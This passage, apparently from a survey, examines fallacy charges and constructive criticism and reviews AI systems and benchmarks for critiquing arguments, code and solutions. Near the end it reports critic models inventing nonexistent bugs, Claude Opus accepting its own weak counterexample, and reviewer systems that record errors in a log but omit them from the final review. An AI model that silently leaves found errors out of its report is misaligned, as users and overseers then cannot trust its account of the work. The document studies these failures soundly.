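Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people judge arguments this way. They had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rate short dialogues from 0 to 10. Arguments from a more reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, and those from a less reliable one, such as passers-by in a television interview, averaged 3.21. This result fits the theory, but it would also fit almost any account of good reasoning. A second, more informative experiment tested whether the ghost argument fails because it goes from a lack of disproof to a positive claim. Some students read that a library catalogue didn't list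 a book as missing from the shelf, so the book was there. This argument has the same structure as the ghost argument, but its average rating was 6.16. The reverse argument, that the catalogue didn't list the book as on the shelf, so it wasn't there, averaged only 4.0. People evidently don't object to the structure itself, although what they find convincing may differ from what should convince them.

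The Bayesian account has two drawbacks for anyone who wants to label fallacies. It requires probabilities, which nobody has for a letter to a newspaper. It also sets no point at which a weak argument becomes a fallacy. Someone can correctly say that the drug is very slightly more likely to be safe because it passed a poor test, but it is a mistake to claim more than the evidence supports. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, accordingly put the word "fallacies" in quotation marks and treat the traditional list as a set of argument forms whose strength varies with their content.

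### Why an invalid pattern isn't enough

Formal fallacies look easier to prove, since a critic can point to the pattern. In 1981 the philosopher Gerald Massey argued that this isn't enough either. Consider:

> If the library is closed, then the library and the pool are both closed. The library is not closed. So it is not true that both are closed.

This argument fits the pattern for denying the antecedent, "if P then Q; not P; so not Q". But it is valid, because if the library is open, the two can't both be closed. It also fits a more detailed, valid pattern, "not P; so not both P and R".

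An argument is valid if it fits even one valid pattern, so fitting an invalid pattern as well doesn't make it invalid. Any argument with two premises, valid or not, fits the invalid pattern "A; B; so C". To prove that an argument is invalid, a critic has to either describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, or rule out every valid pattern, and nobody has a complete list of those for ordinary language. In the earlier example, a critic can describe a council that isn't bankrupt but closes its library because of a leaking roof. That proves the argument invalid, and adding the name "denying the antecedent" doesn't strengthen the proof.

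A critic could reply that a charge needs only good evidence, not proof. If a careful reader can't find a valid pattern and the arguer can't supply one, the argument is probably invalid. This inference is reasonable, but it is an argument from ignorance, so its strength depends on how thorough the search was. Massey's point matters most for systems that translate arguments into logic, such as the one Lalwani and colleagues built. A counterexample from the solver shows only that the formula is invalid. The English argument may still be valid for a reason the translation left out, as in the example of the two dogs fighting in a field.

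### The fallacy fork

Boudry and colleagues extend the doubts to informal fallacies with a dilemma they call the fallacy fork. If the definition of a fallacy is strict enough to cover only plainly bad arguments, hardly anyone commits it outside textbooks. Loosening the definition to cover arguments people really make also lets in good ones.

Strictly defined, *post hoc* is the inference that A must have caused B simply because B came after A. Boudry and colleagues doubt that even committed homeopaths reason this way when a cold clears up after a pill. A looser version says that A plausibly caused B. This covers the homeopath and also someone who eats a mushroom, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushroom. The mushroom argument is better because mushrooms can contain toxins, whereas a homeopathic dilution has no plausible way of working. The mushroom argument would be weaker if the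 person was prone to airsickness and had just taken off in a plane. To judge the argument, a critic needs to know all these facts, which the pattern doesn't include.

Fallacy datasets fit this account quite well. Fallacies written specifically for a dataset tend to be clear but artificial. Annotators of real text often disagree about what is wrong with it, though some of that disagreement has other causes, such as missing context.

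Boudry has since described trying the classroom exercise of looking for fallacies in real life and finding few. In the excerpt published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, he suggests that students who can't find any will stretch the definition until they can. He also reports that many readers didn't believe him. The sceptic Steven Novella told him to get out more and spend some time with active sceptics, and others wrote that examples were abundant. Both sides were relying largely on experience. Benchmark counts don't settle how common fallacies are, since annotators agree only moderately on which texts are fallacious, and some of them may be stretching the definition too.

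A more serious objection is that the dilemma omits a kind of charge that falls between the two definitions. A critic can name the scheme and say which critical question the argument fails: "You are relying on an authority, and she knows nothing about the subject." This charge applies to real arguments and doesn't condemn the good ones. Boudry and colleagues would answer that the criticism lies entirely in the second half of that sentence. That seems right, but it only counts against using the label as a verdict. The label may still help a critic work out what to ask. Their own proposal is similar. When someone brings up an opponent's character, they suggest asking how it bears on the matter at hand and letting the answer show whether the attack was fair. They would drop the word "fallacy" because it tends to end the conversation before anyone asks that question.

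### Describing an argument before judging it

Hinton and Wagemans keep the word "fallacy" but change how a critic decides that an argument is one. They blame much of the trouble with fallacy charges on names like "slippery slope", which many people use both to describe a kind of argument and to condemn it. An analyst who suspects a weakness may then pick the name that matches the suspicion, but the name doesn't show what is wrong with the argument or how to correct it.

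The procedure has two tiers. In the descriptive tier, the analyst restates the argument with one premise and one conclusion, identifies its type, and writes down the "lever", the link between premise and conclusion that people usually leave unsaid. In the evaluative tier, the analyst asks a series of questions about the discussion (does the argument address the issue?), the reasoning (is the premise true, and does the lever give enough support?), and the language (could the conclusion mean more than one thing?). An argument is acceptable unless it fails one of these questions, and a fallacy is a failure on a particular question.

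The sentence about Lena Hart, the actor in the letter about the four-day week, shows what this can achieve. Because each argument has only one premise, her endorsement becomes two arguments:

- The four-day week made her film company more productive, because she says it did.
- The four-day week would make the council more productive, because it made her film company more productive.

The lever of the first argument is that Hart is in a position to know, which is plausible. The lever of the second is that a council resembles a film company in the ways that matter, and the letter gives no reason to think so. An analyst who went straight to "irrelevant authority" would have faulted the first argument, whose weakness is less serious.

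The procedure also gives people who disagree a specific question to argue about. It still requires judgement, and Hinton and Wagemans accept that the analyst has to decide how strong a lever needs to be. They describe the results as repeatable, but their case is theoretical. Someone would have to test whether two analysts who follow the procedure agree more often than the annotators of existing datasets do.

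Their definition of "fallacy" is also much broader than the one used for benchmark labels. An argument with a false premise commits what they call a Premise fallacy, so a system that detected all fallacies in their sense would have to check facts. Under the benchmark definition, a well-reasoned argument from a false premise contains no fallacy.

### Bad arguments for true conclusions

A correct fallacy charge doesn't show that the conclusion is false. "My favourite singer says that smoking causes cancer, so it does" is a bad argument for a true conclusion. The charge removes one source of support, but other arguments may still support the conclusion. In the drug example, if we learn that nobody ever ran the test, the probability that the drug is safe falls from 0.76 back to 0.5, not to zero. Concluding that a claim is false because someone argued for it badly is itself a mistake, which some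 writers call the fallacy fallacy.

A bad argument can occasionally count against its conclusion. A manufacturer with a large research department would probably cite a good trial of its drug if it had one, so if it offers only a singer's endorsement, that is some reason to doubt the drug. How strong a reason depends, as before, on how likely the better evidence would be to turn up if it existed.

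### What a critique adds

Someone trying to improve an argument mainly needs to know what to do next. Van Laar and Krabbe (2011) observe in *The burden of criticism* that some critical reactions give the arguer hardly any clue how to respond, while others convey some or all of the critic's reasons. A bare fallacy charge is close to the first kind.

A fallacy charge also tends to change the subject. A critic who points out that sick days fell elsewhere too is still discussing the four-day week, but calling the argument a fallacy shifts attention to the arguer's conduct and may start a dispute about the accusation. Boudry and colleagues note that people who deny climate change accuse scientists of *post hoc* reasoning when they attribute warming to carbon emissions, and of appealing to the majority when they mention the consensus. Answering these charges takes time and teaches people little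 about the climate.

A good critique makes clear which part of the position it disputes. A critic may doubt a premise, the step from the premise to the conclusion, or the conclusion itself, and each doubt needs a different answer. For example, the claim that sick days didn't fall in Norham needs to be answered with better figures, while the claim that they fell for reasons other than the four-day week needs to be answered with evidence about causes.

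The critic then has to show why the step fails in this case. Pointing out that such steps often fail isn't enough, because the same objection would apply to good arguments that use the same scheme. The critic can cite a relevant fact about Norham or give a plausible account of how the figure came about, for example that staff had fewer sick days because they had fewer working days.

The harm the objection does depends partly on its strength, or how well it refutes the claims it attacks. It also depends on its centrality, or how much the position would suffer if those claims were false. If Hart's endorsement were worthless, the letter would lose little, provided the Norham figure was good evidence. Without that figure, the only support left is an actor's experience of running a film company. A critic who spends three paragraphs on Hart and one line on Norham may be right on every point and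 still mislead the author about what to fix.

Critics should also consider how the author would reply. A critic who suggests that Norham had a mild flu season should expect the author to answer that the decline lasted all year. If the critic has no response to that, the objection was weaker than it looked. Constructive criticism should also say what would repair the argument, whether better evidence, a more modest conclusion, or perhaps a different argument.

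Many of the flaws a critic might raise aren't on any standard list of fallacies. The letter could be wrong about Norham because its writer misread a table and sick days actually fell by a twentieth, though its reasoning would be unchanged. The letter could also leave out something important, such as the cost of hiring people to cover the fifth day. Some lists include cherry-picking, but a critic has to know what the writer left out to apply that label, and pointing out the omission is then the better objection. Or there could be a counterexample, such as another council where sick days rose after the same change. This would refute the claim that a four-day week always reduces sickness, but only weaken the claim that it usually does. In all three cases the critic needs information from outside the letter, and a detector trained only to match wording to labels would miss the problem.

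### Four responses to the letter

Here are four ways to respond to the letter. The facts about the neighbouring councils are as invented as the letter itself.

- **A.** "This is an appeal to irrelevant authority."
- **B.** "This is *post hoc* reasoning."
- **C.** "Sick days also fell by a fifth that year in the neighbouring councils, which all kept a five-day week. So the fall in Norham is little reason to think that the four-day week reduced sickness there."
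- **D.** The same as C, followed by: "Your argument would recover if sick days per hundred days worked had fallen further in councils that switched to four days than in similar councils that didn't. Look for figures from several of each."

| Response | What the author learns is in doubt | Reason given | What the author can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hart's endorsement | She is the wrong kind of source | Delete the sentence or find an expert |
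| B | The cause of the fall in Norham | None beyond the order of events | Guess what else might have caused it |
| C | The cause of the fall in Norham | The same fall happened without the change | Drop the figure or challenge the comparison |
| D | The cause of the fall in Norham | The same fall happened without the change | Look for the figures that D describes |

Response A is easy to act on, but doing so may not help much. The author could replace Hart with a professor of management and still have no good evidence about councils. The charge also depends on the less charitable reading of Hart's endorsement.

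Response B picks out the more important sentence, but its criticism would apply equally well to a before-and-after comparison that had ruled out every other cause. The author might reasonably answer, "What else could it have been?" In the drug example, B is a reminder that unsafe drugs sometimes pass the test, but it gives no idea whether they pass 30% of the time or 90%. Response C provides that kind of information. If sick days fell just as much where nothing changed, a fall in Norham was likely whether or not the four-day week did any good, so the figure is very weak evidence that it did.

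Response C leaves open whether a four-day week reduces sickness, because it undercuts the evidence from Norham but gives no reason to think the policy fails. It also doesn't address the author's most likely reply, which is that sickness may have fallen in the neighbouring councils for another reason, such as a vaccination campaign that Norham didn't run.

Unlike A and B, C depends on facts about the neighbouring councils, and if those are wrong the objection fails. A language model could easily make up such facts, and the false objection would look as specific and persuasive as a true one. Anyone who prefers C to B because it is more informative also has to check its facts.

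The extra sentences in D tell the author what evidence to look for, though they don't make the objection stronger. The choice of measure matters. Suppose that staff in every council used to work 250 days a year and miss ten through sickness. Norham's staff now work 200 days, staff elsewhere still work 250, and sick days have fallen by a fifth everywhere, to eight. In the neighbouring councils the rate has dropped from 4 to 3.2 sick days per hundred days worked, but in Norham it is still 4. An author who followed D's advice would find that Norham, properly measured, did worse than its neighbours, and that any evidence to save the argument would have to come from other councils.

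## Systems that write critical questions, explanations and repairs

Some systems write about the flaw in an argument instead of only labeling it. They may write out the faulty step, generate questions about it, restate the argument to make the step visible, search for a counterexample, or rewrite the argument without the flaw. Each produces part of a critique, but few produce a complete one.

### Writing out the faulty step

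Max Glockner and colleagues' Missci dataset (2024) covers false health claims that cite a real scientific publication. Given the claim and an accurate statement of what the publication found, a model has to write the faulty premise that links the finding to the claim, and name the fallacy. Suppose a study found that a drug kills a virus in a laboratory dish, and someone cites it as proof that the drug cures patients. The missing premise is that whatever kills the virus in a dish also works in the body. Stating that premise gives the reader something specific to dispute, much like the "lever" in Hinton and Wagemans's procedure.

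GPT-4 did fairly well, though Glockner and colleagues considered the task difficult. Their 2025 extension, MissciPlus, adds passages from the publications themselves, which is closer to what a fact-checker works with. These passages sometimes led language models to accept the false claim. Every claim in both datasets is misinformation, so neither can be used to measure how often a model would invent a bad premise for a sound inference.

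### Asking critical questions

A model that generates the question "Did sick days also fall in councils that kept a five-day week?" identifies a weak point in the letter without having to make up figures. The reader still has to find the answer. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence's system takes its questions from a fixed list and answers them itself, but here the model has to write questions that suit the specific argument.

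Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) compared two ways of producing critical questions for 21 passages from US election debates and the BBC's *Moral Maze*. Earlier researchers had marked the argumentation schemes in these passages. In the first method, annotators filled in the blanks in Walton's templates. In one passage, Donald Trump blames job losses on people pouring into the country. This is an argument from cause to effect, so the templates give questions about how strong the link is and whether anything else could be affecting jobs. In the second method, two language models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, generated their own questions.

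The models wrote 495 questions, and 137 of them (28%) passed every check. Many of the others raised new topics, disputed claims the speaker hadn't made, or were so general that they would fit any argument. The true share of good questions is probably higher than 28%, because 117 relevant questions didn't correspond to any argument the annotators had marked, and nobody checked those further.

Adding a definition of a critical question to the prompt lowered the share of relevant questions from 81% to 71% for Llama 2 and from 68% to 29% for Zephyr. With the definition, a third of Zephyr's output was general questions, such as what assumptions the argument makes.

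Walton's templates were more helpful because they covered points that the models tended to miss:

| What the question is about | Questions from templates | Valid questions from models |
|---|---|---|
| How the premises relate to the conclusion | 27% | 21% |
| Evidence | 24% | 27% |
| Exceptions | 18% | 3% |
| Consequences | 11% | 17% |
| The source | 11% | 3% |
| What a term means | 0% | 16% |

Few of the models' questions were about exceptions or the reliability of a source, and none of the template questions were about what a term meant. Only a quarter of the models' valid questions matched a template question. Calvo Figueras and Agerri therefore recommend using both methods to build a reference set.

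They did this on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), which has 4,976 questions about 220 passages. Journalists and fact-checkers gave each question one of three labels, illustrated here with questions about the letter:

- **Useful:** the answer could challenge an argument in the text. "Did sick days also fall in councils that kept a five-day week?"
- **Unhelpful:** the question is valid but unlikely to challenge anything, for example because the answer is common sense. "Do councils want their staff to be productive?"
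- **Invalid:** the question can't challenge any argument in the text, for example because it only tests reading comprehension. "Which council made the change?"

Agreement between annotators reached a kappa of 0.54 in the last trial round. They labelled 61% of the questions in the full set useful, but 43% of those in the test set, for which Calvo Figueras and Agerri chose passages with a more even mix of labels.

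In the benchmark, a model writes three questions about each passage and earns a third of a point for each useful one. Having experts label every new question would be expensive, so a program searches the reference set for a question that asks for the same information, then copies its label. If it finds no match, the new question counts as not useful.

This matching is necessary because language models did very badly at labelling questions directly. Their agreement with human labels never exceeded a kappa of 0.1, even though the prompt included the annotators' criteria. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead matched questions to a large enough reference set, its agreement with the human labels was 0.41. A much simpler program that compares sentence embeddings reached 0.48.

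Of the 11 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, at 56.65 out of 100, and the lowest average was 41.79. These scores are probably a little low, since some useful questions have no match. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A model can score well without varying its questions much. Claude often asked "What evidence supports the claim that…?" and did well because it chose good claims to ask about. Such a question shows the author which claim is in doubt but gives no reason to doubt it. The scoring also doesn't measure how central a question is to the argument, so three useful questions about Lena Hart would earn full marks even if the model never mentioned Norham.

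### The 2025 competition

Thirteen teams competed on the same test passages. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry scored 67.6. Three of the top four teams used the scheme annotations that came with the passages. This is some evidence that knowing the scheme helps, but the teams also used different models and methods.

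Sources disagree about who won CQs-Gen 2025. The organisers' overview reports that the two highest-ranking teams used proprietary models. But Favero and Frases (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, say that their system came first, and it consists of two small open models, one that writes questions and one that selects the best.

Other teams also succeeded by writing many questions and keeping a few. In *ARG2ST at CQs-Gen 2025*, Ramponi, Genoni and Tonelli (2025) trained a classifier to pick out useful questions, and this consistently improved on using a language model alone. *Webis at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) reports a similar benefit from a classifier that ranks the candidates. The Webis system scored 0.57 out of 1 and came fifth.

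In *Mind_Matrix at CQs-Gen 2025*, Mahmud, Hossain and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 rate its own questions from 1 to 5 and try again if the average was below 3.5. Human judges found 57 of the system's 102 questions useful, 27 unhelpful and 18 invalid. The automatic method counted only 43 as useful, largely because it couldn't match 32 to a reference. The failures listed in the paper include a question about whether Hillary Clinton had addressed voter suppression. Llama's ratings were also sometimes wrong, which isn't surprising given how badly models labelled questions in the benchmark.

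### Reconstructing the argument first

A critic who misreads an argument will object to something its author never said. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, try to prevent this with GAAR, a system that restates an argument as a list of premises and a conclusion. It works in six steps:

1. A language model checks the argument for fallacies.
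2. Using the result and a list of argument types, it writes out the premises, including unstated ones, and the conclusion.
3. It translates them into first-order logic.
4. A solver checks that the conclusion follows and removes any premise that the proof doesn't need. GAAR skips this step if the argument contains a formal fallacy.
5. The model translates the formulas back into English.
6. A judge model checks that the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises.

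If the reconstruction fails a check, the system returns to step 2 with feedback. Most everyday arguments aren't deductively valid, so GAAR adds a premise that amounts to "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". Any weakness in the reasoning then becomes a doubtful premise that a critic can point to.

In one of Ryu and colleagues' examples, a writer argues that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. GAAR's first attempt included a premise that would apply to anything that prevents such development. The judge model flagged that this would cover abstinence too, which the writer clearly didn't mean. The second attempt included only the premises that contraception and abortion are relevantly similar in this respect, and that if they are, and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion. Someone who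 rejects the argument can now say which of these premises they dispute.

The final version leaves out the morning-after pill, which the solver had removed from the first attempt because the proof worked without it. The judge still rated the final version complete. But the author used the pill to strengthen the analogy, so a critic who read only the reconstruction would miss the best case for the analogy.

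Using more detailed argument schemes did not improve the reconstructions. Ryu and colleagues tested GAAR with 60 of Walton's argument types and with only four broad ones: deduction, induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation. A judge model compared how faithful the results were to the original arguments, and the 60-type version won 46.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties. GPT-5.2, with a simple prompt and its highest reasoning setting, won 48.8% against the four-type version, so GAAR was hardly more faithful than a strong model working alone. GAAR's reconstructions were always valid, compared with 81% of GPT-5.2's, but this is expected because GAAR revises its output until a solver accepts it.

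Ryu and colleagues also used GAAR to build Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 arguments and their reconstructions. They trained small Qwen models on it, then trained them further on each of seven tasks, such as choosing an argument's missing premise or answering questions about legal reasoning. For the model with 8 billion parameters, training on Arguinas first raised F1 on the legal task from 54.7 to 62.9 and accuracy on logical reasoning questions from 84.5% to 85.4%. Using an older dataset of artificial arguments instead raised the legal score to 61.6, so most of that gain didn't depend on Arguinas.

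The results were less consistent when Ryu and colleagues trained models that could already follow instructions and gave them no further training on the tasks. One model's score on the legal task fell from 65.4 to 61.8, although it improved on five of the other six tasks.

Arguinas includes 297 arguments with deliberately inserted fallacies, but training on them lowered performance, so Ryu and colleagues left them out of the main experiments. They think performance fell because the seven tasks mostly contain arguments without fallacies. If so, the fallacious examples might still help a model that has to criticise bad arguments. None of the tasks tests this, because the model only has to give a label, a score or a choice between options. The experiments therefore can't show whether learning to reconstruct arguments makes a model write better critiques.

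### Finding counterexamples

A critic can refute a general claim with a good counterexample, without naming a fallacy. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, tested whether language models can find counterexamples to definitions. One copy of a model reads a definition and describes a case that the definition gets wrong. Another copy revises the definition, and the process repeats. One series of revisions began with "A game is an activity done for fun". The model suggested a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game, and everyone who judged this counterexample accepted it.

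Later counterexamples were often worse. One proposed that children's make-believe is a game even though it has no fixed rules. Four of the five human judges rejected it, but Claude Opus 4.5, which had also written it, accepted it. The model's explanation included the claim that developmental psychologists and game theorists classify make-believe as a game, an appeal to expert opinion that doesn't name or quote any expert.

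The judges were Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students, who assessed 60 counterexamples written by Opus. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. Pairing each human verdict with the model's verdict on the same counterexample gives 300 comparisons:

| | Human accepted | Human rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 | 120 |

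A human judge rejected 53% of the counterexamples that Opus accepted, but agreed with 90% of its rejections. Opus's rejections were therefore much more reliable than its approvals.

There is no answer key, so these figures don't measure how often either side accepted an invalid counterexample. The human judges also often disagreed with one another (kappas between 0.10 and 0.38). Opus had a kappa of 0.42 with their majority verdict, so it ranked the counterexamples in a broadly similar way, though it was far more lenient.

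In runs of 50 rounds that alternated between three models, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but their accuracy stopped improving after the second round. By Opus's own lenient standard, the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Once the obvious faults in early definitions are gone, a model that must object tends to object to things that aren't wrong, and the next model then adds an exception for a problem that didn't exist. Showing the models all the earlier rounds made little difference.

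This is a warning for anyone who wants a model to keep criticising an argument until it is sound. However, definitions differ from everyday arguments, because one genuine counterexample defeats a definition meant to cover every case but only weakens a claim about what usually happens.

### Repairing a fallacious argument

*DISPUTool 3.0* (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds fallacies in political debates and rewrites them. A classifier marks the fallacious passage and gives it one of six labels, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 model writes a replacement. In one example, the classifier labels "there's been a lot of very divisive, dark things said about Muslims" an appeal to emotion. The replacement, "Numerous statements about Muslims have caused division and concern," uses calmer wording but keeps the same reasoning.

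The reason is the training data, FallacyFix, which Goffredo and colleagues built for the task. Of its 747 repairs, 56% are for loaded language, and the rest are for flag-waving and appeals to pity, fear and popular opinion. It has no repairs for false cause or slippery slope, which an author would usually need better evidence to fix. Goffredo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not work on fallacy types it wasn't trained on.

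Most of their printed examples delete or soften words, which can make an argument worse. One speaker argues that something isn't a choice by describing people who struggled with it for years, some in marriages entered out of convention. The repair reduces this description to "had issues for years". The original may be an appeal to pity, but the details were also the speaker's evidence. If people struggle for years to live differently and fail, that is some reason to think they didn't choose to be as they are.

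Seventeen volunteers rated 15 repairs from the best systems on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were 4.17 for suitability, 4.03 for relevance, and 3.76 for cogency, which covers logic and persuasiveness. The volunteers did not have to say whether the repaired argument was better supported than the original.

Goffredo and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the model which fallacy it is repairing. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar a repair is to the reference version:

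| Model and method | Without the fallacy label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3, a few examples | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, a few examples | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.88 |

In all four cases the model also saw the surrounding text. The label helped Claude and made Llama worse. When the fine-tuned Llama saw only the fallacious passage, the label made almost no difference, with scores of 0.96 without it and 0.97 with it.

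The published tool uses that last version, so its label comes from the classifier, which has a macro-F1 of 0.74. If the classifier flags a good argument as fallacious, Llama will rewrite it anyway. For example, the tool could remove the mention of a real danger from a speaker's fair warning.

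## Scoring critiques against known errors

A critique is easiest to score when someone already knows what is wrong with the text. Researchers usually plant the errors themselves, though some ask experts to mark flaws in existing work or collect papers whose authors later published a correction. An evaluator can then check which errors a critique mentions and whether it also objects to things that aren't wrong.

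### Precision and recall for critiques

Precision and recall are calculated over arguments for a detector and over the points made for a critique. Suppose a council report on Norham's four-day week contains three errors. It adds up a column wrongly, claims that absence fell in the parks department when its own table shows a rise, and compares sick days per year even though staff now work fewer days. A critic makes four points, two of which correctly identify the wrong total and the bad comparison. The other two complain that the report omits the number of staff and the year before the change, but it includes both.

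Two of the four points are correct, so precision is 50%. They cover two of the three errors, so recall is 67% and F1 is 0.57. If both correct points had identified the same error, the wrong total, precision would still be 50%, but recall would drop to 33% and F1 to 0.40.

*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of count. Its method, MetaCritique, uses GPT-4 to split a critique into the smallest statements that make sense by themselves. Precision is the share of those statements that GPT-4 judges factual. Recall is the share of statements from a reference critique that GPT-4 judges to appear in, or follow from, the critique under test. GPT-4 also writes the reference critiques, because they take people a long time to write.

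MetaCritique's F1 had a correlation of 0.84 with human scores for human-written critiques and 0.89 for model-written ones. When GPT-4 rated each critique from 1 to 7 instead, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39. However, people produced the human scores by making the same true-or-false judgements against the same GPT-4 references. The correlation therefore shows that GPT-4 can do the checking, but not that its references list the right flaws. Human raters did give the references an average score of 6.56 out of 7.

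The references averaged seven statements, while the human critiques averaged just over three. A critic who names only the worst flaw will therefore have low recall. Adding trivial points, however, can raise the score. If the critic of the Norham report adds four true remarks about its spelling, six of the eight points are correct. Precision rises to 75% and F1 to 0.71, although the critic has found no other important flaw.

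### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether model-written critiques help people find flaws. Participants read summaries of one aspect of a longer text and listed as many flaws as they could. Some also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With this help, people wrote about 50% more critiques, though the largest increase was in minor ones.

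The extra critiques could have been mistaken, since someone who reads eight objections may accept a few bad ones. Saunders and colleagues therefore included summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the critiques written with help to be valid, and 73% of those written without. The average number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. This is better evidence than the 50% increase because it shows that people found more real flaws, rather than only writing more critiques.

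### Invented problems and nitpicks

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) came from OpenAI, where Saunders's group also worked. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also tried to make sure that an existing critic model missed the bug at least once in three attempts. This process produced most of the training data for CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

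Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique:

- mentioned the inserted bug
- missed any clear and severe problem
- contained a nitpick, meaning a point too trivial to be worth raising
- contained a "fake problem", meaning a bug that wasn't there.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But both models reported nonexistent problems and nitpicks far more often than people did.

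Longer critiques caught more bugs and also contained more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of:

> *r* + λ*n*

Here *r* is a second model's estimate of how highly people would rate the critique, *n* is the number of passages it comments on, and λ is a setting that rewards length. Suppose one critique has *r* = 2.0 and two comments, and another has *r* = 1.4 and five comments. With λ = 0.1 the short critique scores higher, 2.2 to 1.9, and with λ = 0.3 the long one does, 2.9 to 2.6. McAleese and colleagues couldn't say which setting was best, since that depends on how harmful a missed bug is compared with a false alarm. People who edited CriticGPT's drafts caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

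The group also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much in 6% of cases. The comparison is biased in the critic's favor, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and an objection can persuade a reviewer even when it is wrong. Nobody had planted errors in these answers, so the reviewers' judgments could not be checked against known errors.

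Raters agreed more on whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. A drawback of using inserted bugs is that CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely added.

### Recognising a flaw without stating it

A model may be able to tell that a text is flawed but fail to explain the flaw. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two summaries and comparing two ways of choosing the better one. In one, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, and a person judged how serious the stated flaw was. The model's estimates led to better choices, and this gap didn't shrink for more capable models. There was a similar gap on logic puzzles, but the critiques worked better on arithmetic addition and reading comprehension.

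The gap doesn't prove that the model has a specific objection that it leaves out. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise a writer's style and have learned that this writer makes many mistakes. It would then have good reason to predict a flaw without having identified one.

A critic can also succeed where a classifier fails. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether someone had inserted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Similarly, a critic may have a valid criticism of an argument that a fallacy detector labels "no fallacy".

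Some recent systems find errors but leave them out of their written output. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewer of scientific papers that sometimes recorded an error in its working log but not in its final review. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models can recover from mistakes that researchers insert into their reasoning, and reach the right answer, without mentioning the mistakes. A score based on the written critique counts such cases as misses. This is reasonable because the reader never learns of the error, but the score doesn't show developers whether the model needs to get better at finding errors or at reporting them.

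### Locating the faulty step

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) collects long solutions to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts marked where the reasoning went wrong. For the science questions, most experts had doctorates, and they rewrote many of the flawed solutions so that the errors would fool a non-expert with internet access. For surgery, two doctors reviewed every sentence. They agreed that 598 sentences were flawed and disagreed about another 479. The evaluation leaves out the disputed sentences, so it tests models only where the doctors agreed.

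In the later version, Recchia and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Each model judged whether a solution was correct and explained any error it found. A Claude model then decided whether the explanation matched the expert's. The table gives the best result on each task.

| Material | Correct or flawed? (F1) | Error identified | Comparison for identifying the error |
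|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34%, one clinician |
| Science questions | 0.80 | 69% | 79%, o3 when also shown the correct solution |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 82% | 85%, majority of three clinicians |
| Arguments about whether code works | 0.97 | 77% | 60%, programmers |
| Flawed arguments about code that reach the right verdict | Not applicable | 40% | 26%, programmers |

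The two columns of model scores use different measures, so the drop from one to the other doesn't show the size of the gap between judging a solution and identifying its errors. GPT-4o gives clearer evidence of that gap. It was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at judging whether science solutions were correct, but worse at identifying the errors. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) measures the two abilities separately in reviews of hardware designs. GPT-4.1 rejected 112 of 114 faulty designs, but in nine of those cases the defect it described was spurious. Its recall was 98% for verdicts alone and 90% when the reason also had to be correct.

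The last row of the table is the most relevant to everyday arguments. The arguments in that row correctly conclude that a program works, or that it doesn't, but give a bad reason. As with the singer's testimony that smoking causes cancer, the conclusion is right, so a critic can't work backwards from a wrong answer and has to follow the reasoning. The low human score suggests that the experts often disagreed about what the flaw was, so some of the models' "wrong" answers may have been reasonable.

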